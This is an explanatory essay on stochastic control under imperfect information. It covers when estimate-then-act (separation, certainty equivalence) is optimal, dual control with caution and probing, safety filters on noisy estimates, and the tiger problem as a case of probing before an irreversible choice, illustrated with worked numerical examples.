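# When an agent must gather information before it can act safely

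## Estimating first and acting second: what it means and when it is optimal

A physician who sees a patient with unclear symptoms can start treatment at once, based on a best guess of the cause, or order a blood test and wait for the result. Treatment may harm a patient who does not need it, and waiting may harm a patient who does. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025) uses this example to introduce a general problem in which the most important fact is hidden, tests reveal it only in part, and the current choice affects what the agent will know later.

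Engineers meet the same problem in aircraft, power plants and robots, whose controllers must rely on noisy sensors. In the usual design, one part of the controller estimates the system's state from the sensor readings, and another picks the action that would be right if that estimate were exact. This estimate-then-act design is the best possible for one important class of problems. Outside that class it can be wasteful or dangerous, and the agent may have to act to gather information before it can act safely.

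### State, estimate and belief

The *state* consists of the facts about the world that, together with the agent's actions and chance, determine what happens next. An *estimate* is a single best guess of the state, computed from past observations and actions. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states, given those observations and actions. For example, "the patient probably has an infection" is an estimate, while "infection 70%, allergy 25%, something else 5%" is a belief.

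The standard model for such choices is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and the loss from each action in each state. After every action, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, which is the probability it assigns to each state. It adjusts these probabilities for the action's possible effects, multiplies each one by the chance of getting the new reading in that state, and rescales them to add up to one.

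A small POMDP from Kreidl shows how an estimate can leave out information needed to choose the best action. A machine is in either good or bad condition, and a sensor gives the wrong indication 30% of the time. In one version, the machine starts out bad with probability 0.35, a repair costs 5, and running a bad machine for one period costs 50. If only one period remains and the sensor indicates "good", the probability that the machine is bad is 0.1875 by Bayes' rule. The best single guess is that the machine is good, so an operator who has only this estimate will run it, at an expected cost of 0.1875 × 50, or about 9.4. Since a repair costs only 5, an operator who has the full belief will repair the machine.

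Besides changing the state, an action can also change how uncertain the agent will be later. Control theorists call this the *dual effect*. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives the examples of walking closer to read a sign and switching on a light before searching a room. A *probe* is an action chosen at least partly for the information it will produce. The *value of information* is the gain in expected outcome from choosing after an observation instead of before it. Uncertainty can also call for *caution*, which means weakening or avoiding an action because its effect is uncertain.

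Where some states are forbidden, such as a collision or an overheated motor, designers often add a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a forbidden state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides such a filter into a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a test for proposed actions, and a rule that overrides any action that fails the test. A *safety monitor* only estimates from observations whether the system is, or soon will be, in a forbidden state, and leaves the response to a person or another component.

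### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

Estimating first and acting second is optimal in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems, which are named for their three assumptions of linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The equations are easiest to read when the state is a single number, such as a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. When the state has several numbers, a, b and c become matrices, and the argument stays the same.

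The state x at step k + 1 depends on the previous state, the action u and a random disturbance w:

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + b uₖ + wₖ

The sensor gives a reading y, which contains noise v:

yₖ = c xₖ + vₖ

The disturbance and the sensor noise are Gaussian, average zero, and have known variances W and V. They are independent of each other, of the starting state and of the actions. The controller must minimise the expected total of a penalty on deviations and a penalty on effort, over n steps:

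J = E[ q xₙ² + Σ (q xₖ² + r uₖ²) ]

If the controller could read the state exactly, the best action would be proportional to it:

uₖ = −Lₖ xₖ, with Lₖ = a b pₖ₊₁ / (r + b² pₖ₊₁)

Here pₖ measures how much a squared unit of deviation at step k will cost from then on under good control. The designer computes it backwards from the last step, starting with pₙ = q:

pₖ = q + a² pₖ₊₁ − a² b² pₖ₊₁² / (r + b² pₖ₊₁)

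Neither formula contains anything about the sensor.

With a noisy sensor, the controller needs an estimate, and the Kalman filter supplies it. The filter keeps two numbers, the estimate m and the variance S of its error. At each step it first predicts. The predicted state is a mₖ + b uₖ, and the variance of the prediction error is Tₖ₊₁ = a² Sₖ + W. When the new reading arrives, the filter corrects the prediction in proportion to the surprise:

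mₖ₊₁ = (a mₖ + b uₖ) + Kₖ₊₁ [ yₖ₊₁ − c (a mₖ + b uₖ) ]

Kₖ₊₁ = c Tₖ₊₁ / (c² Tₖ₊₁ + V)

Sₖ₊₁ = (1 − c Kₖ₊₁) Tₖ₊₁

A precise sensor (small V) gives a large gain K and a large correction. When the sensor is noisy, the filter relies mostly on its prediction.

The optimal controller simply puts the estimate where the true state would go: uₖ = −Lₖ mₖ. To see why, rewrite the cost by completing the square, as Georgiou and Lindquist do in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) for the version of the problem in continuous time. In discrete steps the result is:

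J = (terms that no action can change) + E[ Σ gₖ (uₖ + Lₖ xₖ)² ], with gₖ = r + b² pₖ₊₁

With perfect information the controller could make every square zero. With a noisy sensor it cannot, so write the state as the estimate plus an error, xₖ = mₖ + eₖ. The estimate is the average of the state given all the data, so the error averages zero whatever the data are, and it has no correlation with anything the controller computes from them, including the action. The cross term therefore vanishes:

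E[(uₖ + Lₖ xₖ)²] = E[(uₖ + Lₖ mₖ)²] + Lₖ² E[eₖ²]

The last expectation is the error variance Sₖ. The action −Lₖ mₖ makes the first term on the right zero, so a controller could do better only by giving up some immediate performance for a smaller error later. In the LQG problem, actions cannot change Sₖ. The controller knows its own action, so the term b uₖ enters both the true state and the prediction and cancels in their difference. The formulas for T, K and S contain no actions or readings, so, as Kreidl observes, an engineer can compute the error variances before the system starts. Sensor noise still raises the total cost by the sum of gₖ Lₖ² Sₖ, but no choice of action can reduce that sum.

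Corva gives a one-step numerical example. Let a, b, c and both noise variances equal 1, and let the initial estimate be 0 with variance 1. Whether the agent stays put (u = 0) or moves (u = 2), the prediction variance is 2 and the error variance after the reading is 2/3. Now suppose the sensor's noise variance grows with distance from the origin as 1 + x², evaluated at the predicted position. Staying put still leaves an error variance of 2/3, but moving raises the noise variance to 5 and leaves an error variance of about 1.43. The dynamics are still linear and the noise is still Gaussian, but the action now has a dual effect, so the step in the proof that removed Sₖ from the decision no longer works.

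Georgiou and Lindquist write that the early literature often made the mistake of assuming, without further argument, that the control does not affect the error variance. A control law can be a complicated nonlinear function of the sensor readings, and a proof has to rule out that some such law extracts more information from the sensor than a simpler one would. In discrete time the proof is short. Each action depends only on readings that have already arrived, so the controller can subtract the effect of its past actions from every new reading and recover what the sensor would have shown without any control. Both series of readings therefore carry the same information under any control law. In continuous time there is no such delay between reading and action, so Georgiou and Lindquist admit only control laws for which the feedback equations have exactly one solution for every possible path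 of the noise. They prove the result for that class, including cases where the noise is not Gaussian and can jump.

### Three claims about separation

The LQG controller has two properties that textbooks often treat as one. *Certainty equivalence* means that the best action is the one that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. *Separation* means that engineers can design the estimator and the controller independently without losing performance. Writers also use "separation" for results about controllers that receive a belief, and may be tempted to stretch it to safety filters. What the word means in each case depends on what the controller receives and what the designer wants from it.

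A controller that receives only the belief, meaning the probabilities of the present states, can do as well as one that receives the full history, as long as one agent makes all the observations, remembers them and chooses all the actions. In a POMDP, the expected cost of any plan depends on the past only through the belief, so two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action. This holds for nonlinear systems and for any costs that add up over time. The estimator applies Bayes' rule, and its design involves neither the costs nor the control law. The controller, however, has to account for how each action will change the belief, so it will run a diagnostic test whenever the test is worth its cost. The optimal controller is hard to compute. Kreidl found an analytical solution extremely cumbersome beyond two periods even for the two-state machine, and the computation required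 by the exact method generally grows exponentially with the number of periods. The result fails when several controllers act on different information that they cannot share. Corva explains that Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample, the classic case, has two such controllers, and that linear control laws can then be strictly suboptimal even though the problem is linear, quadratic and Gaussian.

A controller that receives only the estimate is optimal in special cases, of which LQG is the best known. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that in discrete time the result also holds for non-Gaussian noise if the dynamics and the sensor are linear, although computing the best estimate is then nonlinear. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) shows that when the input affects the observation, the LQG controller can be optimal, suboptimal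 or even a local maximum of the cost, even though the dynamics remain linear. In one of its examples, an input adds to the cost but does not move the state. The full-information law never uses this input, since a controller that already has the state gains nothing from a better reading, and the resulting controller amounts to a sequence of actions planned in advance. *Online Digital Twins* (2026) likewise notes that planning from an average saves computation but, outside the linear Gaussian case, ignores both the present uncertainty and the effect of future observations.

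Another result with the same name concerns stability. In linear systems whose equations do not change over time, an engineer can design a stable estimator and a stable controller separately and be sure that the combination is stable, though not necessarily optimal. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) examines how this guarantee can fail in nonlinear systems, where a fast manoeuvre can leave the controller acting on a very inaccurate estimate.

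None of this justifies a safety filter that receives only the estimate. The LQG theorem concerns average cost, and a quadratic cost penalizes some states more than others but forbids none. The gain Lₖ does not depend on Sₖ, so the controller acts the same way whether its position error is typically a centimetre or a hundred metres. Suppose the estimate lies one unit short of a forbidden region and the error variance is 2/3, as in Corva's example. The probability that the true state is inside the region is about 11%, but a filter that checks only the estimate would not intervene.

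*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) calls it unsound to run a standard safety filter on an estimate, partly because the true state may already be in the unsafe set when the filter steps in. This risk grows with sensor noise. A Kalman filter does not remove the problem. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) uses one and still has to construct a new safety condition on the estimate so that the true state is safe. Limiting expected cost does not help either, because, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, such a limit cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe.

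### The 1974 theorem and its correction

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, asked when a controller may ignore the dual effect. They distinguished passively adaptive policies, which learn from whatever readings come in, from actively adaptive policies, which can also choose actions for the information they will reveal. Active adaptation is possible only if the control has a dual effect.

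Their main theorem is that, for systems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and a possibly nonlinear sensor, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order. Having no such effect means that past actions do not change the covariance of the estimation error (the variance S, when the state is one number). The "if" direction follows the LQG argument above, since the controller can ignore the error term if no action can change it. More surprisingly, the converse also holds, so if acting on the estimate is optimal for every choice of weights, actions never change the error covariance.

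Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in the proof of that second direction. If acting on the estimate is optimal, the part of the future cost that comes from estimation error either does not depend on the present action or is lowest at the certainty-equivalent action. Bar-Shalom and Tse dismissed the latter, arguing that the certainty-equivalent action changes with the effort penalty r while the error term does not, so that action could not minimize the error term for every r. But when the estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero for every r, so it can minimize the error term for every r.

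Derpich and Yüksel then built a system in which the action has a dual effect, yet certainty equivalence holds for all cost weights. The state is one number that starts from a bell curve centred on zero, and the dynamics are linear. The sensor gives no information at odd steps and shows only whether the state is positive or negative at even steps. At step 1 the estimate is zero, so the certainty-equivalent action is also zero. The action has a dual effect because it also changes how much the sensor will reveal at step 2. The sign is most informative if the controller does nothing, because positive and negative are then equally likely. Pushing the state far to one side makes the sign almost certain in advance, so the reading adds little information. With both coefficients of the dynamics set to 1, the expected error variance at step 2 is about 0.73 after no push and about 1.41 after a push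 of 2. Doing nothing at step 1 is therefore best both for the immediate cost and for learning.

Derpich and Yüksel also proposed a weaker condition that is still sufficient. The original 1974 condition requires that no sequence of actions change the estimation error, including actions that no sensible controller would take. Derpich and Yüksel require this only within a set of policies that contains the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. They illustrate the difference with a sensor that is exact while the state stays within certain bounds and noisy outside them. If the disturbances are small enough, the optimal controller always keeps the state within the bounds, so its readings are exact. The 1974 condition still fails, because an extreme action could push the state out of bounds and make the reading noisy, but this doesn't affect how the controller should act.

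Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, showed that acting on the estimate can still be optimal at a single decision in a model where a larger input always gives a more informative reading. This holds if acting on the estimate minimises the immediate cost and the expected future cost does not depend on the present input. For the approach to be optimal over a whole sequence, both conditions would have to hold at every step. A designer therefore has good reason to act on the estimate when there is no dual effect, and may still be right to do so when there is one. That depends on whether a different action would provide information that lowers later costs by more than the action adds to the immediate cost.

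### What the theorem takes for granted

The LQG result assumes that actions cannot change the estimation error, and many real systems violate this assumption. Actions do affect what the controller learns when the system's response to commands is unknown, or when a sensor works better in some places than in others. In these cases, a policy based on the estimate alone cannot choose an action for the information it would provide.

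The theorem does not cover hard limits. A controller can achieve the lowest possible average cost and still violate a hard limit, because a rare large deviation may add little to the average. To exclude forbidden states, a designer needs to know both the estimate and how wrong it could be.

The LQG problem also contains no irreversible choices. There is no limit on the size of an action, and as long as the controls can reach every part of the state, the controller can correct today's mistake tomorrow with a finite penalty. A physician who has removed an organ cannot undo the removal. When choices can be irreversible, the agent needs to watch for the *commitment*, the first action after which it can no longer stay safe under some possibility it has not yet ruled out. Any probe has to come before the commitment, because information that arrives later may be too late to prevent a disaster.

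Finally, the theorem assumes that the controller's model is correct. The proof works because the Kalman filter's computed error variance does not depend on the readings, but this also means that even a very strange reading cannot raise it. If the real disturbances are larger than the model assumes, the estimate can drift far from the truth while the computed variance stays small. A full belief has the same weakness. Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the likelihood of the new evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero, and a controller that plans its probes from that belief will assign no value to testing for it.

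## A machine whose response is unknown: caution, probing and controllers that stop learning

The LQG theorem assumes the controller knows how strongly the system responds to each command. The pilot of an unfamiliar aircraft doesn't know this, and neither does the controller of a motor whose load has just changed. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named such problems *dual control*. As Corva explains, Feldbaum observed that the controller must both steer the state towards its target and disturb the process enough to learn how it responds. These aims can conflict, because the command that best steers the state now may reveal little about how the system responds.

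The conflict already appears in a machine whose position x is a single number. The controller has to bring x to zero, and each unit of its input u moves x by an unknown amount b:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t)

The controller measures x exactly but does not know the gain b. The gain may be negative, in which case a push one way moves the machine the other way. Since b helps determine what happens next, it is part of the state. The controller's belief about b has mean m and variance P. Helmersson and Åström devoted a 1986 paper to this kind of system, and *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) uses a slightly more general version to explain why dual control is hard.

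In the LQG problem the controller knows the gain, so the effect of its input cancels out of the prediction error. Here the predicted position is x + m u and the true position is x + b u. The error, (b − m) u, has variance P u². A larger input therefore makes the next position less predictable, but it also makes the next reading more informative about b.

### Certainty equivalence, caution and turn-off

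A certainty-equivalent controller treats the mean m as if it were the true gain. It solves x + m u = 0 and applies u = −x/m. A cautious controller instead minimises the expected square of the next position, which includes the variance of the prediction error:

E[(x + b u)²] = (x + m u)² + P u²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious action:

u = −m x / (m² + P)

If P is zero, this is the certainty-equivalent action. As P grows, the action shrinks towards zero.

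Suppose x = 1, m = 0.5 and P = 1, so the controller is not even sure of the sign of b. The certainty-equivalent action, −2, would bring the machine to zero on average, but the expected squared position would be 4, compared with 1 for doing nothing. The cautious action, −0.4, lowers the expected squared position to 0.8.

For a single step, the cautious action is the best possible. It is also the best last step of any longer plan, because no later decision can use what the last action reveals. Earlier in a plan, however, caution can prevent learning. To see this, add a random disturbance with variance W to each step, so that one reading no longer reveals b exactly. If the belief about b is Gaussian, Bayes' rule changes the variance to

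P_next = P / (1 + P u² / W)

With W = 1 and the numbers above, the certainty-equivalent action would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.2, while the cautious action reduces it only to 0.86. If P is 10 instead of 1, the cautious action is about −0.05 and the variance falls only from 10 to 9.77. For a given x and m, the cautious action reduces the variance by the largest proportion when P equals m², and by a smaller proportion as P rises above that.

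Control theorists call this *turn-off*. High uncertainty makes the action small, a small action produces little information, and so the uncertainty persists. It can grow if b drifts. In the example with P = 10, any drift that adds more than 0.23 to the variance at each step outweighs what the controller learns. The cautious action is proportional to x, so the controller may start learning again once disturbances have pushed the machine far from its target, but that deviation may already have caused damage. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2025) therefore recommends cautious controllers for systems with constant or almost constant parameters and considers them unsuitable for general time-varying systems.

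### A machine with an unknown sign

Turn-off is complete when the mean of b is zero. Suppose b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the machine starts at x = 1, and the aim is to minimize the sum of the next two squared positions. The cautious formula gives u = 0. The next reading is x = 1 whatever the sign of b, so the belief about b doesn't change and the second action is also zero. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2.

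Now let the first input be a probe of 0.2. The machine moves to 1.2 or 0.8, with an expected squared position of (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. An exact reading shows which way it moved, so the second input can bring it to zero. The total cost is 1.04, a little over half the cost of doing nothing. With exact readings, any nonzero probe u reveals the sign, and the total cost is 1 + u². Every nonzero probe smaller than 1 therefore beats doing nothing, but there is no best probe in this idealised case, because a smaller one always lowers the total.

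Real sensors are noisy, and real machines often have limits. Suppose the position must never exceed 1.2 in either direction, and each reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest safe first probe is now 0.2. The controller must then decide whether the machine is at 1.2 or 0.8, and the natural dividing line, 1.0, is only one standard deviation from either position. With a single reading, the controller therefore infers the wrong sign 16% of the time. A full correction based on the wrong sign doubles the initial error. If the machine is at 1.2 and the controller concludes it is at 0.8 with a negative gain, it applies an input of +0.8 and drives the machine to 2.0, far past the limit.

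Averaging four independent readings halves the noise and reduces the chance of a wrong sign to 2.3%. A single reading after a probe of 0.4 would be just as reliable, but half the time that probe would push the machine to 1.4. The table compares the options, counting several readings as part of the same step. A "hedged" correction minimizes the expected loss given the reading, and it is smaller when the reading is ambiguous.

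| First input | Readings before the second input | Second input | Expected cost | Chance of passing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | none | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | one, exact | full correction | 1.04 | 0 |
| 0.2 | one, noisy | full correction | 1.67 | 16% |
| 0.2 | one, noisy | hedged correction | 1.49 | 11% |
| 0.2 | four, noisy | full correction | 1.13 | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | one, noisy | full correction | 1.25 | 51% |

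Probing and then making a hedged correction after one noisy reading has a clearly lower expected cost than doing nothing, but it breaks the limit about one time in nine. If each extra reading takes a whole step, three more add about 3.1 to the cost, because the machine stays far from its target in the meantime. A controller that minimises average cost would not wait for these readings, but one that has to respect the limit may need them.

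More readings cannot make the full correction completely safe. Because the noise is Gaussian, no number of readings can rule out either sign, and the only inputs that are safe under both signs keep the total push within 0.2. The designer therefore has to specify an acceptable risk of applying the full correction with the wrong sign. Ten readings bring that risk below 0.1%.

### Caution and probing as parts of the expected cost

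The unknown-sign machine is an extreme case, since caution there leads to no action at all. More often the best action is a compromise. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, found a way to see what goes into it. They approximated the expected future cost of an action as the sum of three terms:

J = J_D + J_C + J_P

The deterministic term J_D is the cost if everything matches the controller's best estimates. The caution term J_C comes from present uncertainty and future disturbances. The current action cannot remove these, but it can change how much harm they do. For example, a larger input amplifies the effect of uncertainty about the gain. The probing term J_P comes from the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and an informative action reduces that uncertainty. The weight on this remaining uncertainty approximates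 the value of information.

Their example is a machine like the one above with a constant push added:

x(k+1) = 0.7 x(k) + b u(k) + 3.5 + disturbance

In the first of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases, the machine starts at zero and runs for two steps, b has mean −0.5 and variance 0.5, and the cost penalises both positions and both inputs. The deterministic term is lowest at a first input of 2.53, which is the certainty-equivalent action. As the input grows, the caution term rises much more steeply than the probing term falls, so the sum of the three terms is lowest at 1.33. To check this approximation, Bar-Shalom and Tse estimated the true expected cost of each candidate input from 10,000 simulated runs. The best first input was 1.63, so caution did matter more than probing here, but the approximation was too cautious.

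In another case they set the mean of b to zero and lowered the penalty on inputs. The certainty-equivalent controller, a cautious one and two other adaptive algorithms all chose a first input of zero, at an expected cost of 24.10. The controller with the probing term chose 2.40, which lowered the expected cost to 18.70. The best first input was 1.67, with an expected cost of 17.60. Turn-off raised the expected cost by more than a third compared with the best input, and the probing controller avoided most of that increase even though its input was clearly too large.

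Adding a probing term did not always help. In the first case, the purely cautious controller came within 0.1% of the lowest cost and did slightly better than the controller with the probing term. In the last case, the cost did not include the position after the first step, so probing could do little harm. The best first input was 0.85, well above the certainty-equivalent 0.34, but the controller with the probing term chose 0.08 and had the highest cost of all the algorithms tested. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that none of the approximate algorithms was always best. They suspected that the cautious controller did well partly because the problems lasted only two steps, which left little time to use new information.

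The purely cautious controller is passively adaptive, and adding the probing term makes it actively adaptive. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) calls passive learning accidental, because a passively adaptive controller can update its belief perfectly after every step without ever probing.

### Why exact dual control is rarely computable

In principle, dynamic programming solves the whole problem. The designer starts at the last step, where the cautious action is optimal, and works backwards, choosing at each step the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected future cost. This is already difficult with two steps. Klenske and Hennig show that the second action depends on the updated mean and variance of b. Both are fractions with the first input in the denominator, and the mean also has the first input in the numerator. The designer then has to average the square of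 the resulting expression over all possible gains and disturbances, and that average has no closed form. Longer horizons make the expressions more complicated. Wang and colleagues observe that the optimal cost generally has no formula even in a model with no moving state, where each reading is an unknown number times the input, plus noise.

Numerical methods can replace the formula with a table, but the table grows very quickly. For the simple machine with a Gaussian belief, a table with 100 values each for x, m and P has a million entries. Tse's 1974 simulations used a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. Even a Gaussian approximation to the belief about those nine quantities requires nine means and 45 variances and covariances. With only ten values for each, the table would have 10⁵⁴ entries. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, notes that the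 optimal solution is fairly straightforward to characterise but numerically demanding.

In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) studied a simplified model in which the surprise in each reading can take only countably many values. They proved that this model has an optimal policy and that standard iterative methods converge to the optimal cost. They left open how closely the model's solution matches that of the original Gaussian problem.

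*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) replaces average cost with a worst-case guarantee and derives an explicit controller. It applies to systems with a single input whose dynamics without that input are known, and it works for a whole set of possible gains, including gains of opposite sign. The controller adds a random component to its input until it has enough data, then becomes certainty-equivalent. In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the gain.

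Most practical designs use simpler remedies. Ritschel lists several, including a minimum size for the input, an upper limit on the uncertainty, and a small test signal added to the cautious action. Another option is to reward the controller for reducing uncertainty. For the simple machine, one version of this gives the action

u = −m x / (m² − ρP)

Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious controller, and setting it to 0 gives the certainty-equivalent one. A positive ρ makes the controller use larger inputs to learn more. The method works only if ρP is smaller than m². Otherwise the reward for learning grows faster than the penalty for a large input, and no finite input is best. The method therefore fails on the unknown-sign machine, where m is zero and probing matters most.

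### When the action changes the sensor

A controller can face the same conflict even if it knows exactly how the machine responds. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, studied linear systems in which the input also changes the strength of the sensor signal. With one state variable and one input, the reading is

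y = (c₀ + c₁ u) x + noise

If c₀ + c₁u is zero, the sensor shows only noise. The Kalman filter still gives the best estimate, but the accuracy of that estimate now depends on the inputs. In a two-step problem, the part of the expected cost that depends on the first input has the form

f(u) = α u² + 2β x̂ u + γ / ((c₀ + c₁ u)² + κ)

Here x̂ is the initial estimate, and the other Greek letters are positive constants in the example below. The first two terms are the ordinary control cost, which the standard LQG controller minimises. The last term is the cost of a poor estimate at the second step, and it is largest where the sensor shows only noise. If the standard action falls exactly at that point and the sensor is accurate enough elsewhere, the action is a local maximum of the total cost, so a small change of input in either direction lowers that cost.

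In one of their numerical examples, the initial estimate is 0.1 with variance 2, and the standard first input is about −0.05. If c₀ makes this input cancel the signal, f is about 0.65. The two best inputs, about 0.14 and −0.25, lower f to about 0.20. Including the part of the objective that no input can change, the total falls from about 4.98 to 4.52. The loss from using the standard input is moderate in this short problem, and it disappears as that input moves away from the point where the sensor fails.

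In a longer simulation of 100 steps, Sattar and colleagues modelled a system with a position and a velocity, where the position signal depended on the applied force. Towards the end, the standard controller used smaller and smaller inputs, so the signal faded and the filter's error grew without settling. They also found that the error stays bounded under any inputs if the sensor has a component that no input can cancel and that component alone is enough to track the state. A designer might meet this condition by adding a second sensor that works whatever the controller does.

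Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, asked whether such losses keep growing over time. In their model the sensor gives no information unless the controller acts. A certainty-equivalent controller with a small estimate takes a small action, gets a weak reading and forms an even smaller estimate. It gradually turns itself off, though here because of a small estimate rather than caution.

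They compared it with a plan fixed in advance that ignores all readings. When the readings are weak enough, no controller can beat the fixed plan by more than a constant amount, however long the system runs. When they are strong enough, certainty equivalence beats the fixed plan by an amount that grows in proportion to the running time. In a range between these extremes, certainty equivalence gains only a constant amount, while a controller that sometimes probes gains an advantage that keeps growing. Their probing controller acts on the estimate most of the time. It adds a push only when the estimate is small, uncertainty is almost as high as it would be without any readings, and it has not probed recently.

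In *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026) let the controller choose its own probing inputs. Their method plans several steps ahead using both the estimate and its error variance. To make the plan computable, it assumes that each future reading will match its prediction, but it still calculates how much each planned input would reduce the uncertainty. It outperformed the standard controller in some simulated settings. The method is approximate and does not guarantee stability.

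### The case for simple exploration

Results from machine learning show that, for an important class of problems, a good controller does not have to plan its experiments carefully. These results are stated in terms of *regret*, which is how much worse a controller does in total over T steps than one that knew the system from the start.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, for unknown linear systems with a quadratic cost, the cost gap between a certainty-equivalent controller and the optimal one scales with the square of the error in the estimated model. The simple machine shows why, since acting on an estimate m of the gain b leaves a position of x(1 − b/m). A 10% error in the estimate therefore leaves about 1% of the squared position, and a 1% error leaves about 0.01%. Once the estimate is fairly good, planning around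 the remaining uncertainty brings little benefit.

The controller still needs data to reach that point, and it can get them by adding random noise to its inputs. Noise with variance s adds roughly s to the regret at each step, or sT over T steps. By then the model's squared error is roughly 1/(sT), and acting on a model with that error for T steps adds about 1/s. The total is smallest when s is about 1/√T. Regret then grows like √T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

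Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that no algorithm can improve on this √T growth in the general case. Certainty equivalence with continual random exploration achieves it, and its dependence on the number of states and inputs is also optimal, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing experiments more cleverly could therefore reduce the constants but not the rate. The result shows that the probes can be simple, but it does not support pure certainty equivalence, which adds none.

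The proofs assume that the system is linear and does not change over time, that the cost is quadratic, and that the controller reads the state directly. (Mania and colleagues extend the result on the cost gap, but not the one on regret, to noisy readings.) The run must be long enough for early losses to average out. The algorithm of Simchowitz and Foster also starts with a controller known to keep the system stable. No simple linear rule can be that controller for the unknown-sign machine, because u = −Kx brings x to zero only if K is between 0 and 2 when b is +1, and between −2 and 0 when b is −1.

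Most importantly for safety, these problems have no forbidden states. Suppose the unknown-sign machine is at x = 1, its limit is 1.2, and the controller explores with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each probe adds only 0.01 to the expected squared position, but it has a 2.3% chance of pushing the machine past the limit. Over 100 probes from the same position, the chance of at least one violation is about 90%.

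## The tiger problem: what an observation is worth before an irreversible choice

The tiger problem separates acting from learning, unlike a push on a machine with an unknown gain, which both moves the machine and reveals the gain. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) used the problem in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* to illustrate how good policies for POMDPs behave. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door to the reward earns 10, and opening the door to the tiger brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time.

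In the original version, a new round starts after the agent opens a door, with the tiger behind a random door. To make the choice irreversible, suppose the problem ends when the agent opens a door. The agent may also walk away at any time for a reward of 0. Listening is a pure probe because it doesn't move the tiger, and opening a door is the commitment.

### Working out when to open

Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. After a sound from the left, Bayes' rule gives

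p_new = 0.85 p / (0.85 p + 0.15 (1 − p))

Each sound from the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. Sounds from opposite sides therefore cancel, and the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other. Starting from 50%, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is on the side with more sounds when the difference is one, 97.0% sure when it is two, and 99.45% sure when it is three.

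If r is the probability that the tiger is behind the door the agent would open, opening it is worth

10 (1 − r) − 100 r = 10 − 110 r

Opening a door has a positive expected value only if r, the probability that the tiger is behind it, is below 1/11, or about 9%. Opening a door without listening first is worth −45. After one sound, r is 0.15 for the door on the other side, and opening it is worth −6.5, so one sound never justifies opening a door. A controller that received only the estimate "the tiger is on the left", without its probability, would open the other door anyway.

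Consider an agent that has the full belief but looks only one observation ahead. Whatever it hears first, its best choice afterwards is to walk away for a reward of 0, which it could have done without listening. Listening subtracts 1 from its reward, so it leaves immediately. The first sound is valuable only if the agent can combine it with a second. Suppose it plans to listen twice and open a door only if the sounds agree. Both sounds are correct with probability 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.0225, so the plan's expected reward is 7.225 − 2.25 − 2 = 2.975.

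Better plans let the number of sounds depend on what the agent hears:

| Plan | Average number of sounds | Chance of the tiger when opening | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away at once | 0 | never opens | 0 |
| Open at once | 0 | 50% | −45 |
| Listen once, then open | 1 | 15% | −7.5 |
| Listen twice, open if the sounds agree | 2 | 3.0% | 2.975 |
| Listen until one side leads by two | 2.7 | 3.0% | 3.99 |
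| Listen until one side leads by three | 4.2 | 0.55% | 5.16 |
| Listen until one side leads by four | 5.7 | 0.10% | 4.19 |

When the agent opens only one door, the best plan is to wait for a lead of three. For the original, repeating problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is enough. Their agent discounts later rewards and starts a new round after each door, so listening also delays the next reward. Even without discounting, a lead of two would yield a reward of about 1.08 per step in the repeating problem, compared with about 0.98 for a lead of three.

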